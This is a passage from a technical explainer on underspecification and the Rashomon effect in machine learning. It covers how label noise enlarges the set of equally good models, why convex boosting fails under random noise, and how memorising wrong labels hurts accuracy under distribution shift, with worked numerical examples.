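This version assumes Jordan's independent errors, so the two approaches test much the same thing. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* uses permutation tests on its medical results to separate the skin types with a real spread from those where noise alone could explain it. The latter are not evidence for underspecification, but they don't count against it either, because a real difference can go undetected in a small group.

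Jordan's results under distribution shift agree with the retraining experiments. He trained 1,000 copies of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy would vary on several kinds of test if each were unlimited in size. The standard deviation was 0.034 points for the ordinary ImageNet test, 0.071 for ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way, and 0.257 for a set of sketches. Two other shifted sets also gave much larger values than ImageNet-V2. He says nobody knows why the variation appears together with the shift. This is what we would expect from underspecification, but a quarter of a point is small, and far below the 2.4 points for pixelated photographs, so the effect of the seed evidently depends a great deal on the particular shift.

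### Accuracy on the line

Another objection accepts that runs vary but denies that the held-out score is a poor guide. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy under distribution shift against its held-out accuracy, and for many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. Changing the amount of training data or stopping the training early moved a model along the line but not away from it.

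The usual measure of how well such a line fits is $R^2$, the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. It was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years than the training data. (The axes use a *probit* scale, which stretches the two ends, so the distance from 98 to 99 per cent is about eleven times the distance from 50 to 51.) The models generally did worse on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Miller and colleagues conclude that for these shifts, improving held-out accuracy reliably improves accuracy on the new data.

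Held-out accuracy can predict accuracy under shift well across varied models but poorly among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, because the copies differ so little in held-out accuracy. Suppose a varied collection of models has held-out accuracies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the line relating them to accuracy under shift has a slope of 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.99. The scatter around the line then has a standard deviation of about 1 point. Now suppose the held-out accuracies of a group of retrained copies have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. If the copies scatter around the same line as much as the other models do, the line contributes a standard deviation of 0.1 points to their accuracies under shift, and the scatter contributes about 1 point. The correlation between the two accuracies is therefore about 0.1 among the copies, compared with 0.995 in the varied collection.

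Copies of a single network probably scatter less than models of many types, which would make the correlation stronger. But Jordan's figures for real networks give a similar result. His copies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ImageNet and 0.257 on sketches. With a slope of 1, the line could account for less than 2 per cent of the variance in the sketch scores.

The held-out score is therefore useful for choosing between a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and one that is right 80 per cent, but little help in choosing between two that are both at 80. In the example with a scatter of 1 point, however, the choice between those two matters little, since they would typically end up only a point or so apart. Where models fall this close to the line, underspecification has a modest effect on average accuracy, but it may still have a large effect on behaviour that an average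 doesn't capture, such as reliance on gender.

Many of the tightest linear fits come from mild shifts, where researchers rebuilt a familiar test set as faithfully as possible. Miller and colleagues also found looser fits. For animal photographs from new camera traps, $R^2$ was 0.881 among models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 among those trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines. With random noise added to CIFAR-10 photographs, the linear trend largely disappeared.

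The worst exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Models classify each image by whether it contains tumour tissue, and the shifted test uses images from a hospital that supplied no training data and stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with a held-out accuracy of 95 per cent, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent. The variation remained after averaging each type of model over ten runs, so the seed can't be the only cause. The choice of network or training settings also mattered, and held-out accuracy didn't predict which choices would work well at the new hospital. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't make held-out accuracy a better predictor.

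Miller and colleagues suggest that the similarity of images from the same slide or hospital may contribute to the differences between models. A thousand nearly identical images test a model little more thoroughly than one does, so a single difference in how two models process a stain could change thousands of answers. Results at one new hospital would then be a poor predictor of results at the next, but the errors would still matter at a hospital using the model that performs worse there.

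Models with higher held-out accuracy can also do worse under shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on several real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Wrong labels in the training data can have the same effect. Some models did well on both tests on Camelyon17, but when the relation is inverse, the models that do best on the new data have lower held-out scores. This is closer to structural conflict, as with the mask box.

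Teney and colleagues also point out a problem with the common practice of choosing models by their held-out score before testing them on shifted data. When held-out score and performance on shifted data are inversely related, this practice discards the models that would have done best on the shifted data. A study that follows it could report that good held-out scores go with good performance on shifted data because it never tested the models that would have shown otherwise.

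## Measuring the set of equally good models, and how label noise enlarges it

Retraining a network 50 times gives 50 models out of a vast number that might score equally well. To learn how far equally good models can differ, researchers also study the whole set. The idea comes from Breiman's Rashomon effect. He retrained a small neural network 100 times on data with only three input features and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, as Hsu and Calmon recount in *Rashomon Capacity* (2022). Rudin notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that Breiman quoted an earlier warning, made in 1989 by the statisticians McCullagh and Nelder, that data often point "with almost equal emphasis on several possible models".

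Later researchers gave the effect a formal definition. Take a model class $\mathcal H$ and let $\hat h$ be its member with the lowest empirical risk. For a tolerance $\tau$, the *near-optimal set*, or *Rashomon set*, is

$$\mathcal S_\tau=\{h\in\mathcal H:\ \hat R(h)\le \hat R(\hat h)+\tau\}.$$

With $\tau=0.01$, every model within one percentage point of the best belongs to it.

### Counting the conflicts

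Suppose five models each answer a yes-or-no question about the same ten patients.

| Model | Patients it gets wrong | Error rate | Patients on whom it disagrees with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 8 | 20% | none |
| B | 7, 9 | 20% | 8, 9 |
| C | 8, 10 | 20% | 7, 10 |
| D | 6, 7 | 20% | 6, 8 |
| E | 1, 2, 3 | 30% | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 |

With a tolerance of zero, the near-optimal set consists of A, B, C and D. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the model class in this set. If the class is the clinic's 256 "or" rules and only these four reach the lowest error, the ratio is 4/256, or 1.6 per cent. The ratio does not depend on how often the four models disagree.

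*Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one member of the set disagrees with a chosen baseline model. With A as the baseline, this happens for patients 6 to 10, so the ambiguity is 50 per cent. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of answers that could change if the clinic replaced the baseline with a single other member. Here it is only 20 per cent, because B, C and D each disagree with A about two of the ten patients.

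If C were the baseline, the discrepancy would be 40 per cent, since C and B disagree about four patients. The ambiguity would still be 50 per cent, because whenever two members disagree about a patient, at least one of them disagrees with the baseline. *Pairwise disagreement* needs no baseline, because it averages over all pairs of members. The six pairs here disagree about 2.7 patients on average, or 27 per cent.

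Hsu and Calmon point out that counting final answers can exaggerate a conflict. If one model gives a patient a 49 per cent chance of flu and another gives 51, they nearly agree, but a cut-off at 50 turns their predictions into opposite answers. *Rashomon capacity* compares the probabilities themselves. For one input $x$, put weights $P$ on the members of the set and find the compromise prediction $q$ with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from theirs. Then choose the weights that make this smallest average as large as possible:

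$$C(x)=\sup_{P}\,\inf_{q}\ \mathbb E_{h\sim P}\,D\big(h(x)\,\|\,q\big).$$

With logarithms to base 2, the capacity is $2^{C(x)}$. It is 1 when all members give the same probabilities, and it equals the number of classes when every class has a member that assigns it probability 1. It is 1.0002 for the models at 49 and 51 per cent and 1.44 for models at 10 and 90 per cent.

Hsu and Calmon proved that, however large the set, a case's capacity is determined by at most as many models as there are classes. On a yes-or-no question, these are the models that give the lowest and highest probabilities. A single outlying model can therefore raise the capacity, just as it can raise the ambiguity.

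### Which tolerance, and which data?

Widening the tolerance can raise the ambiguity but never lower it. If the clinic accepts models up to 10 points worse than the best, the set also includes E. The ambiguity rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the discrepancy from A rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Readers need to know the tolerance to interpret either figure.

Researchers also differ in which data they use to measure the risk. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set by error on test data, relative to a satisfactory reference model instead of the best one. *Data as a Lever* (2025) defines it by loss on the training data and counts conflicts on the test data. A clinic would most like to know which models are near-optimal for all future patients, but nobody can compute that set.

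The choice between training and held-out data matters a great deal when the model class is flexible. Suppose 30 per cent of the training labels are wrong and a network has memorised them all. Its training error is zero, while the correct rule has a training error of 30 per cent. A near-optimal set measured on the training data therefore includes the network and excludes the correct rule at any sensible tolerance. Held-out data avoid this problem, but if the tolerance is smaller than the test's sampling error, which models are included depends partly on chance.

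Finding every member of the set is usually impossible. Small *decision trees*, which sort examples by a few yes-or-no questions, are an exception, because a program called TreeFARMS can list all the near-optimal ones. For neural networks, researchers can only use the models their training procedures reach, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the "empirical Rashomon set". Because this set leaves models out, ambiguity measured on it can be lower than on the full set.

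For small models, a small collection may underestimate ambiguity only slightly. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small collection showed nearly as much ambiguity as about two million trees. The collection has to be diverse, which requires varying the training data as well as the models' parameters.

### What random label noise does to the tolerance

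Random label noise at rate $\eta$ turns a true risk of $R(h)$ into an expected risk of $(1-2\eta)R(h)+\eta$, by the same reasoning that gave the formula for observed accuracy. If $h^*$ is the best model in the class, subtracting its noisy risk cancels the last term:

$$R_\eta(h)-R_\eta(h^*)=(1-2\eta)\big(R(h)-R(h^*)\big).$$

Label noise shrinks the measured performance gap between the best model and every other model. A tolerance of $\tau$ on the noisy labels therefore admits models that are up to $\tau/(1-2\eta)$ worse than the best one on the true labels, where $\eta$ is the noise rate. With 30 per cent noise, a tolerance of 2 points admits models up to 5 points worse.

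Suppose the best model has a true error rate of 10 per cent and an expected error of 34 per cent on the noisy labels. With a tolerance of two percentage points, a model counts as equally good if its expected error on those labels is at most 36 per cent, which corresponds to a true error rate of 15 per cent. On clean labels, the limit would have been 12 per cent.

An engineer who knew the noise rate could reduce the tolerance to 0.8 points and recover the original set. The noise makes models harder to distinguish from the best one without improving any of them. Detecting the smaller gap on a finite test takes many more items.

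No such correction exists if the noise rate $\eta(x)$ varies with the input. Each error then lowers the score in proportion to $1-2\eta(x)$, so errors count for less where labels are noisier. Suppose clerks mislabel 40 per cent of badly handwritten forms and none of the neat ones. A model that is wrong about 10 per cent of patients, all with badly handwritten forms, scores 2 points below a perfect model. A model that is wrong about 5 per cent, all with neat forms, scores 5 points below, so it looks worse despite making half as many errors.

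### From noisy data to simpler models

Noise can also change the set through the choices people make when they build models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace the following path:

1. Noise raises the variance of the loss.
2. The higher variance makes models generalise worse from training data to new data.
3. The analyst notices and switches to a simpler model class.
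4. A larger share of the simpler class is near-optimal.

Their account covers outcomes that are partly random, such as whether a released prisoner will reoffend, as well as wrong labels.

They proved the claim about variance. With the 0–1 loss, a model of risk $R$ loses 1 with probability $R$ and 0 otherwise, so its loss has variance $R(1-R)$. Random label noise changes this to

$$(1-2\eta)^2R(1-R)+\eta(1-\eta).$$

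For any model better than guessing, the variance grows with $\eta$. A model with a true error rate of 10 per cent has a variance of 0.09 on clean labels and 0.224 with 30 per cent noise. Semenova and colleagues proved similar results for noise that varies with the input and for two classes with bell-shaped distributions that move closer together.

The link from variance to generalisation is weaker, because it rests on an upper bound. Let $N$ be the number of models that are near-optimal for the whole population, and $\sigma^2$ the largest variance of the loss among them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, each of these models has a true risk that exceeds its training error on $n$ examples by no more than

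$$\frac{2}{3n}\log\frac N\delta+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac N\delta}.$$

For 1,000 examples, 1,000 models and 95 per cent confidence, increasing the variance from 0.09 to 0.224 raises this limit on the gap between training and test error from 4.9 to 7.3 percentage points. The higher limit allows a larger gap but doesn't prove that one occurs.

The switch to a simpler class assumes an analyst who uses cross-validation and simplifies the model when it does poorly on new data. Semenova and colleagues simulated this procedure on four datasets. As they added label noise, the gap between training and validation accuracy widened, and the decision trees selected by cross-validation became shallower. An analyst who uses the same large network for everything would not make the switch, so the later steps of the argument would not follow.

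A small decision tree shows why simpler classes have a higher Rashomon ratio. With one question and two leaves, there are four ways to assign yes-or-no answers to the leaves, and perhaps only one is good. Adding a useless question below each leaf gives four leaves and 16 ways. Often the only good one gives each pair of new leaves the same answer as the leaf they replaced, so the share of good trees falls from a quarter to a sixteenth.

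Semenova and colleagues proved that, for decision trees whose branches all have the same length, the ratio falls with each added level of questions. The proof assumes that the data include enough uninformative features and that each leaf of a near-optimal tree is correct clearly more often than not. For other models the evidence is empirical. Across 19 datasets, the ratio fell as trees grew from one level to seven, or as linear models grew from one feature to four.

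Even when near-optimal models make up a larger share of the simpler class, there may be fewer of them in total, and they may disagree less. The path is therefore a better explanation of why simple models often do well on noisy data than of why equally good models contradict each other.

For the second question, a more useful result keeps the model class fixed. Semenova and colleagues call a model's list of answers on the dataset its *pattern*, and count identical patterns once. *Pattern diversity* is the average share of cases on which two patterns differ, with each pattern also paired with itself. If a share $a_i$ of the patterns is right about case $i$, it equals

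$$\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i(1-a_i),$$

so cases that split the models evenly contribute most. For models A to D it is 20 per cent. It is lower than the pairwise disagreement of 27 per cent because no pattern disagrees with itself.

They proved that pattern diversity has an upper limit that rises with random label noise. If the best model has a training error of 5 per cent and the tolerance is 1 point, the diversity can't exceed 13 per cent. If noise raises that error to 30 per cent, the limit rises to 45 per cent. This is only an upper limit, so the diversity could in theory stay small even as noise increases.

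Semenova and colleagues added up to 25 per cent label noise to 12 datasets and used TreeFARMS to count the near-optimal trees. On average, the number of trees rose with the noise. Diversity also rose on most of the datasets but stayed about the same on two, probably because their labels were already hard to predict. They acknowledge that the connection rests mostly on experiments, and they leave open how far it extends to other classification losses. With a loss that weights some errors very heavily, a single outlier could determine which models count as near-optimal.

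For ridge regression, they proved directly that noise raises the Rashomon ratio, though this noise is in the inputs rather than the labels. Boner, Chen and colleagues followed up in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* by asking how much simpler a model we can expect at a given noise level. They also proved that several kinds of noise act like a penalty on complexity.

### Balancing and filtering the data

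Routine data preparation can also change the set. In *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity*, Cavus and Biecek (2024) studied 21 datasets in which one class was rarer than the other. Analysts often *balance* such data by copying rare examples, deleting common ones or constructing artificial ones. With a tolerance of 0.05, the ten balancing methods raised both the discrepancy and the *obscurity*, which is the average conflict with the best model. Six of the ten also improved predictive performance, so an analyst might still accept the extra conflict.

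Cavus and Biecek also tried filtering, which keeps only the input features that have a statistically significant relation to the label. They found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered data in discrepancy (p = 0.88) or obscurity (p = 0.78). When they took the balancing method into account, filtering significantly increased obscurity. These results don't support their conclusion that filtering reduces the conflict.

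Their comparison of datasets is more informative. Obscurity had a rank correlation of about 0.75 with measures of how badly a straight boundary separates the two classes. This fits the noise explanation, but classes can also be hard to separate when every label is correct.

### Freedom or arbitrariness?

Researchers disagree about whether a large near-optimal set is an advantage. Rudin thinks it is, because it lets people choose a simple model. Suppose the set contains a complicated curve and every curve close to it. One of those nearby curves is probably smoother and simpler, and it is near-optimal too. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out conditions under which a large set is guaranteed to contain a simpler model that is still accurate. The main condition is that simple functions can closely approximate the complicated ones.

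Rudin came to this view through work on New York's power grid, where her team predicted manhole fires and explosions from dispatchers' notes and cable records dating back to the 1880s. No complex method beat logistic regression, a simple linear method. Power engineers could also understand the simple models, and their comments helped the team find problems in the data, which improved accuracy.

Rudin suggests that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in image recognition than in such problems, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Yet the retrained copies of ResNet-50 often disagreed about ImageNet photographs.

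People can use the same freedom to choose a fairer model. Under US law, a company whose model has discriminatory effects may be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Someone has to look for that alternative, because a model picked at random from the set may be far more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one (*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, 2026).

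Hsu and Calmon emphasise the harm to individuals. A lender may refuse someone a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved, and if a few companies supply models to the whole sector, every lender may refuse the same person. They call such decisions arbitrary. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, reject the word because a lender has a justification for using a model that serves its purposes, even if other models would serve them equally well. They agree that relying on one model can be unfair for other reasons, such as its use by many lenders at once. The dispute is therefore partly about what "arbitrary" means. On either view, whether such an applicant gets a loan depends on which of several equally accurate models the lender uses.

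Jain and colleagues also tested whether the set of equally good models gives as much freedom of choice as it is said to. They simulated enrolment in a hospital care programme, using artificial records modelled closely on real ones. Patients qualified if they had at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the following year. In each simulation, a model ranked 1,000 patients and the top-ranked patients got the places. To get near-optimal models, the team changed the input features, resampled the training data, shuffled its order or altered the networks' weights, then kept the models whose validation loss was within 0.01 of the best.

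Many of these models chose the same patients. When there were places for a quarter of the patients and about a third qualified, shuffling the data produced roughly 960 near-optimal models but only about 75 different lists. Across the simulations, any two lists gave a patient the same outcome about 95 per cent of the time. Lists drawn at random from all those with equally many qualified patients did so about 75 per cent of the time. Depending on the method, between 10 and 30 per cent of qualified patients were not on any model's list.

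Choosing a different model would not have made the list much fairer either, because all the models gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. In the simulations with places for a quarter of the patients, the Black patients on even the fairest list from each method had 10 to 20 per cent more chronic illnesses than the white patients.

Lists with equally many qualified patients and no such gap did exist, but drawing them up requires knowing who will turn out to be qualified, which no hospital knows when it fills the places. Jain and colleagues hope that knowing such lists exist will prompt hospitals to collect better information.

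They also tried a lottery that needs only one model. It gave three-quarters of the places to the top-ranked patients and drew the rest at random, with odds weighted by score, from those ranked just below. When a third of patients were qualified and there were places for a quarter, the lottery's lists varied slightly more than those from any of the four methods. Of the patients it chose, 86.9 per cent were qualified, compared with 87.3 to 87.7 per cent for the four methods. When more than half of the patients were qualified, changing the input features produced more varied lists than the lottery did.

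## Training on randomly wrong labels

Random label noise at a rate below one half leaves the expected ranking of classifiers unchanged on training data, as it does on test data. A clinic that searches its 256 "or" rules for the one that best matches its records can therefore find the best rule despite typing errors, if it has enough records.

Diochnos gives a proof that shows how many are enough. Suppose one of the rules is perfect, and the clinic wants a rule with a true error rate below $\varepsilon$. Noise shrinks the expected gap between the perfect rule and a rule with error $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon(1-2\eta)$. If every rule's measured disagreement is within half that gap of its expected value, no rule with an error of $\varepsilon$ or more can come first. For a class of $|\mathcal H|$ rules, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this with probability $1-\delta$ once the number of records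 $m$ satisfies

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

For 256 rules, a target error of 5 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives these numbers:

| Noise rate | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7,400 |
| 10% | 11,500 |
| 20% | 20,500 |
| 40% | 185,000 |
| 45% | 739,000 |

These figures are conservative, and sharper bounds grow with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. More training examples can make up for moderate label noise, but the number needed rises steeply as the noise rate approaches one half.

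The clinic also needs an upper limit on $\eta$ to use the formula. It can get one from the records, because a perfect rule disagrees with a share $\eta$ of them on average. In Angluin and Laird's procedure, the clinic guesses limits of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, draws a new sample for each, and stops when some rule's disagreement rate is well below the limit. The first guess requires about 320 forms, and the clinic accepts it if some rule disagrees with fewer than one label in eight.

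This estimate assumes that the class of rules contains the true one. If the noise rate is 10 per cent and the best rule is wrong about 10 per cent of patients, the lowest expected disagreement is 18 per cent, the same as for a perfect rule with 18 per cent noise. The ranking of the rules is still correct, and 18 per cent is a safe upper limit on the noise rate, but a method that needs the actual rate would use 18 per cent instead of 10.

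### Four examples that defeat a convex loss

A laptop can count the errors of 256 rules, but a *linear classifier* has infinitely many possible settings. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Finding the weights that make the fewest errors can be very hard, so engineers usually minimise a *convex* loss, a bowl-shaped substitute for the error count in which training can't get stuck at a point that is only a local minimum. The common logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the classifier's total, with its sign reversed if the label is "no". The loss is close to zero for a confident right answer, and for a wrong answer it grows with the classifier's confidence.

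*Boosting* methods such as AdaBoost minimise losses of this kind to combine many simple classifiers into a weighted vote. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that random label noise at any rate above zero can reduce the accuracy of such a vote to 50%. Their dataset has four examples with two features each, and the correct label is always "yes". Some of the feature values depend on a small positive number $\gamma$.

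| Example | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | $1$ | $0$ | 1 |
| Puller | $\gamma$ | $5\gamma$ | 1 |
| Penaliser | $\gamma$ | $-\gamma$ | 2 |

The classifier computes $\alpha_1x_1+\alpha_2x_2$, with no constant term. Since $x_1$ is always positive, a classifier that uses only $x_1$ gets all four right, and boosting easily finds a perfect classifier when the labels are clean.

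Suppose that $\gamma=0.01$ and that 10 per cent of each example's labels are flipped. The total for the large-margin example is $\alpha_1$. With nine right labels for every wrong one, the logistic loss on this example is lowest when the total is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Beyond that, the loss on the wrong label rises faster than the combined loss on the nine right ones falls, so $\alpha_1$ settles at about 2.3.

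On the other three examples, a weight of 2.3 contributes only 0.023, so their totals depend almost entirely on $\alpha_2$. Raising $\alpha_2$ by 1 adds 0.05 to the puller's total and subtracts 0.01 from each penaliser's. The loss falls until $\alpha_2$ reaches about 18.8. The puller's total is then 0.96 and each penaliser's is −0.16, so the classifier labels both penalisers "no".

| Weights | True errors | Disagreement with noisy labels | Average logistic loss |
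|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1=2.3,\ \alpha_2=0$ | 0 of 4 | 10% | 0.594 |
| $\alpha_1=2.3,\ \alpha_2=18.8$ | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.568 |

Choosing the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels would still give the perfect classifier, as the theory guarantees. But the logistic loss is lower for the classifier that is wrong half the time, and adding more records with the same share of wrong labels would not change that.

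Long and Servedio's proof covers every smooth convex loss that never rises as $z$ increases, is still falling at $z=0$ and approaches zero for confident right answers. The right value of $\gamma$ depends on the loss and the noise rate, so the theorem shows that each such method fails on some dataset, not that it fails on most. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds doesn't prevent the failure, and neither does setting a limit on the total weight in advance. Long and Servedio left open whether a limit adjusted to the data would help, though they suspected it would not.

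They also tested a larger version, with 4,000 examples and 21 features that each take the value 1 or −1. Both labels occur, and a majority vote of the features is always right. All of the first 11 features agree with the label in the large-margin examples and the pullers, but only five of them do in the penalisers, so a learner that relies too heavily on those 11 features will get many penalisers wrong. With 10 per cent label noise, the average training error after 100 rounds was 33 per cent for AdaBoost, 30 for LogitBoost and 27 for MadaBoost, whereas the majority vote would disagree with only about 10 per cent of the training labels. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) traces LogitBoost's failure on this kind of problem to the mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers, which influence training much more than any single penaliser does.

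### The class or the loss

Many later papers took the result to mean that label noise makes convex losses fail. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that the linear model class is more to blame. They designed a boosting algorithm that can minimise the same losses over several model classes and ran it on noisy versions of the four examples. When $\gamma$ was small enough, the linear classifiers did no better than chance, often after only a few rounds. Decision trees classified every example correctly with all four losses tested, as did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples.

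A decision tree avoids the problem because each of its leaves has its own score. If a share $p$ of the examples in a leaf are truly "yes", noise changes the recorded share to $\eta+(1-2\eta)p$, which is above one half whenever $p$ is. So the leaf gives the same answer as before if the loss treats the two classes alike. Once the tree has put the penalisers in a different leaf from the large-margin example, a wrong label on that example has no effect on them.

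The four examples are a very easy test for a tree, though, because every correct label is "yes". A tree with no splits that always predicts "yes" would label all four correctly, and so would a linear classifier with a constant term. The constant would not fix the linear classifier in the 21-feature problem, where each kind of example is equally likely to have either label.

This is a form of misspecification, because no model in the linear class gives the true probabilities of the noisy labels, even though the class contains a perfect classifier. Under 10 per cent noise, each of the four examples has a 90 per cent chance of being recorded as "yes", so the total would have to be 2.2 for every one. No choice of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ achieves that when $\gamma$ is 0.01. Minimising the logistic loss finds the closest fit to these probabilities that the class allows, and that fit gives two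 of the examples a total with the wrong sign.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson write in the abstract of *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), the later conference version of their paper, that neither the loss nor the algorithm is to blame. Their preprint is more careful and adds that blaming the model class alone would also go too far. The arithmetic supports the preprint, because changing either the loss or the model class fixes the problem. Trees succeed with the logistic loss, and linear classifiers succeed if the learner counts errors directly. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) also reports experimental evidence that BrownBoost, a boosting method with a non-convex loss, withstands random noise. Long and Servedio had already explained that their argument depends on the linear class, since a learner free to use any function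 could give all its errors the same low loss.

A richer class has drawbacks, too. Mansour and colleagues' guarantee for trees allows for exponentially more rounds of boosting than their guarantee for linear classifiers. Their analysis also assumes that the training data cover every possible input, so it doesn't address the risk that a flexible model will memorise wrong labels.

### When a few wrong labels help

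Flipping a label with probability $\eta$ is equivalent to replacing it with the result of a coin toss with probability $2\eta$, since half the tosses will give the correct label anyway. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, use this to split the expected loss on noisy labels into two parts. If $L(f)$ is the expected loss of a predictor $f$ on correct labels and $C(f)$ is its expected loss on labels decided entirely by coin tosses, the noisy loss is

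$$(1-2\eta)\left[L(f)+\frac{2\eta}{1-2\eta}\,C(f)\right].$$

When the loss is the error rate, $C(f)$ is one half for every predictor, so the noise adds a constant and the ranking of predictors doesn't change. With the logistic loss, $C(f)$ grows with the size of the scores, because a label chosen by coin toss often differs from a confident prediction. The noise therefore penalizes confidence. This penalty kept $\alpha_1$ down to 2.3 in the four-example problem.

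The straight-line loss $1-z$, called the unhinged loss, is convex and also makes $C(f)$ constant. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) examines how accurate the resulting classifiers are. The loss is immune to random noise but can fail on clean labels, because a large total on one example can outweigh wrong answers on others. Suppose three examples are all labelled "yes", with one at $(0.1,\,1)$ and two at $(0.1,\,-0.2)$. If the length of the weight vector is fixed, the best direction under this loss is the sum of the examples, $(0.3,\,0.6)$. This direction misclassifies the last two examples by giving them a negative total, although $x_1$ alone would classify all three correctly.

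The penalty on confidence can be useful when a linear classifier separates the training examples perfectly. Doubling all its weights then leaves every answer unchanged but lowers the logistic loss, so no finite set of weights is best. Scaling up the weights along any direction that separates the two classes brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so minimizing the loss does not by itself determine the direction. The final classifier depends on the training algorithm and on when it stops.

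Flipping a few labels can stop a classifier's weights from growing without limit. Suppose a single feature is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". With correct labels, the loss $\log(1+e^{-w})$ keeps falling as the weight $w$ grows. If 5 per cent of the labels are flipped, the average loss is lowest at $w=\ln 19$, or about 2.9. Lee and Barber proved that, under mild conditions on the features, a linear classifier's loss very probably has a minimum at finite weights once the noise rate exceeds a threshold, which shrinks as the amount of data grows.

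In such cases noise removes some underspecification, although it usually makes the set of near-optimal models larger. It can't remove all underspecification, because if patients always tick boxes 2 and 5 together, for example, the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, whether or not some labels are wrong. The new minimum also depends on which labels are flipped, so a different set of typing errors would give a different classifier.

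Lee and Barber simulated data with 50 features and flipped between 0 and 20 per cent of the labels. A small amount of noise substantially reduced the logistic loss on test data when there were 400 training examples, but brought no noticeable improvement when there were 2,000. They measured only the logistic loss and left open whether the noise would also reduce the number of wrong answers. An ordinary penalty on large weights has much the same effect without corrupting any labels.

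### Fitting every wrong label

A very flexible model class avoids the failure that Long and Servedio found. The Bayes classifier is the same for noisy labels as for correct ones, and a flexible network can approximate it with enough data. But the same flexibility lets the network *interpolate*, or fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones.

The damage depends on how much each memorised label affects predictions on other inputs. Suppose 20 per cent of training labels are wrong and a classifier copies the label of the single most similar training example. Even if that example always has the same true class as the input, the classifier will be wrong 20 per cent of the time, however much training data it has. A majority vote of the 15 nearest examples would lower the error rate to about 0.4 per cent, but the classifier would no longer fit every training label.

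Interpolation can be almost harmless if the model spreads each memorised label thinly over many features. Suppose one feature, the signal, is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Another 10,000 *nuisance features* are unrelated to the label and vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear model gives the signal a weight of 1. To memorise one wrong label, the nuisance weights must move that example's total by 2, from 1 to −1 or from −1 to 1. The smallest weights that do this are the example's own nuisance values multiplied by about 2/10,000 to raise the total, or −2/10,000 to lower it.

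On a new input, those tiny weights add a random amount with a standard deviation of only 0.02. For $m$ memorised labels and $k$ nuisance features, the standard deviation is about

$$2\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}.$$

With 100 wrong labels, the standard deviation of the random amount is 0.2. An answer changes only if the random amount exceeds 1, or five standard deviations, so held-out accuracy remains almost perfect. With 2,500 wrong labels, the standard deviation is 1 and about 16 per cent of answers change. Held-out accuracy therefore stays high when the model learns the signal well and has far more nuisance features than wrong labels to memorise.

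But suppose that when the model is used, the mean of each nuisance feature shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, always in the direction that lowers the model's total. With 100 memorised labels, these 10,000 small shifts lower the total by about 1.6. The average total for a "yes" falls from 1 to −0.6, and the model predicts "no" for nearly everyone. Its held-out score does not reveal this weakness. A shift of the same size in directions unrelated to the weights would typically change the total by about 0.02, so the harm comes from the alignment between the shift and the memorised errors.

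### A better held-out score and worse results under shift

In many collections of models, those with higher held-out accuracy are also more accurate under distribution shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that this relation can reverse when models memorise noisy labels, so that the models with the best held-out accuracy do worst under shift.

Their first experiment trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was less than five. They flipped some of the labels at random and coloured the digits so that colour matched the label for 35 per cent of the digits in one training group and 70 per cent in the other. In the shifted test, which had no label noise, colour matched the label for only 10 per cent. They trained small networks, with widths from 16 to 2,048 units per layer, until the networks fitted every training label. At low noise rates,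 networks with better held-out accuracy also did better on the shifted test, but at higher rates they did worse on it.

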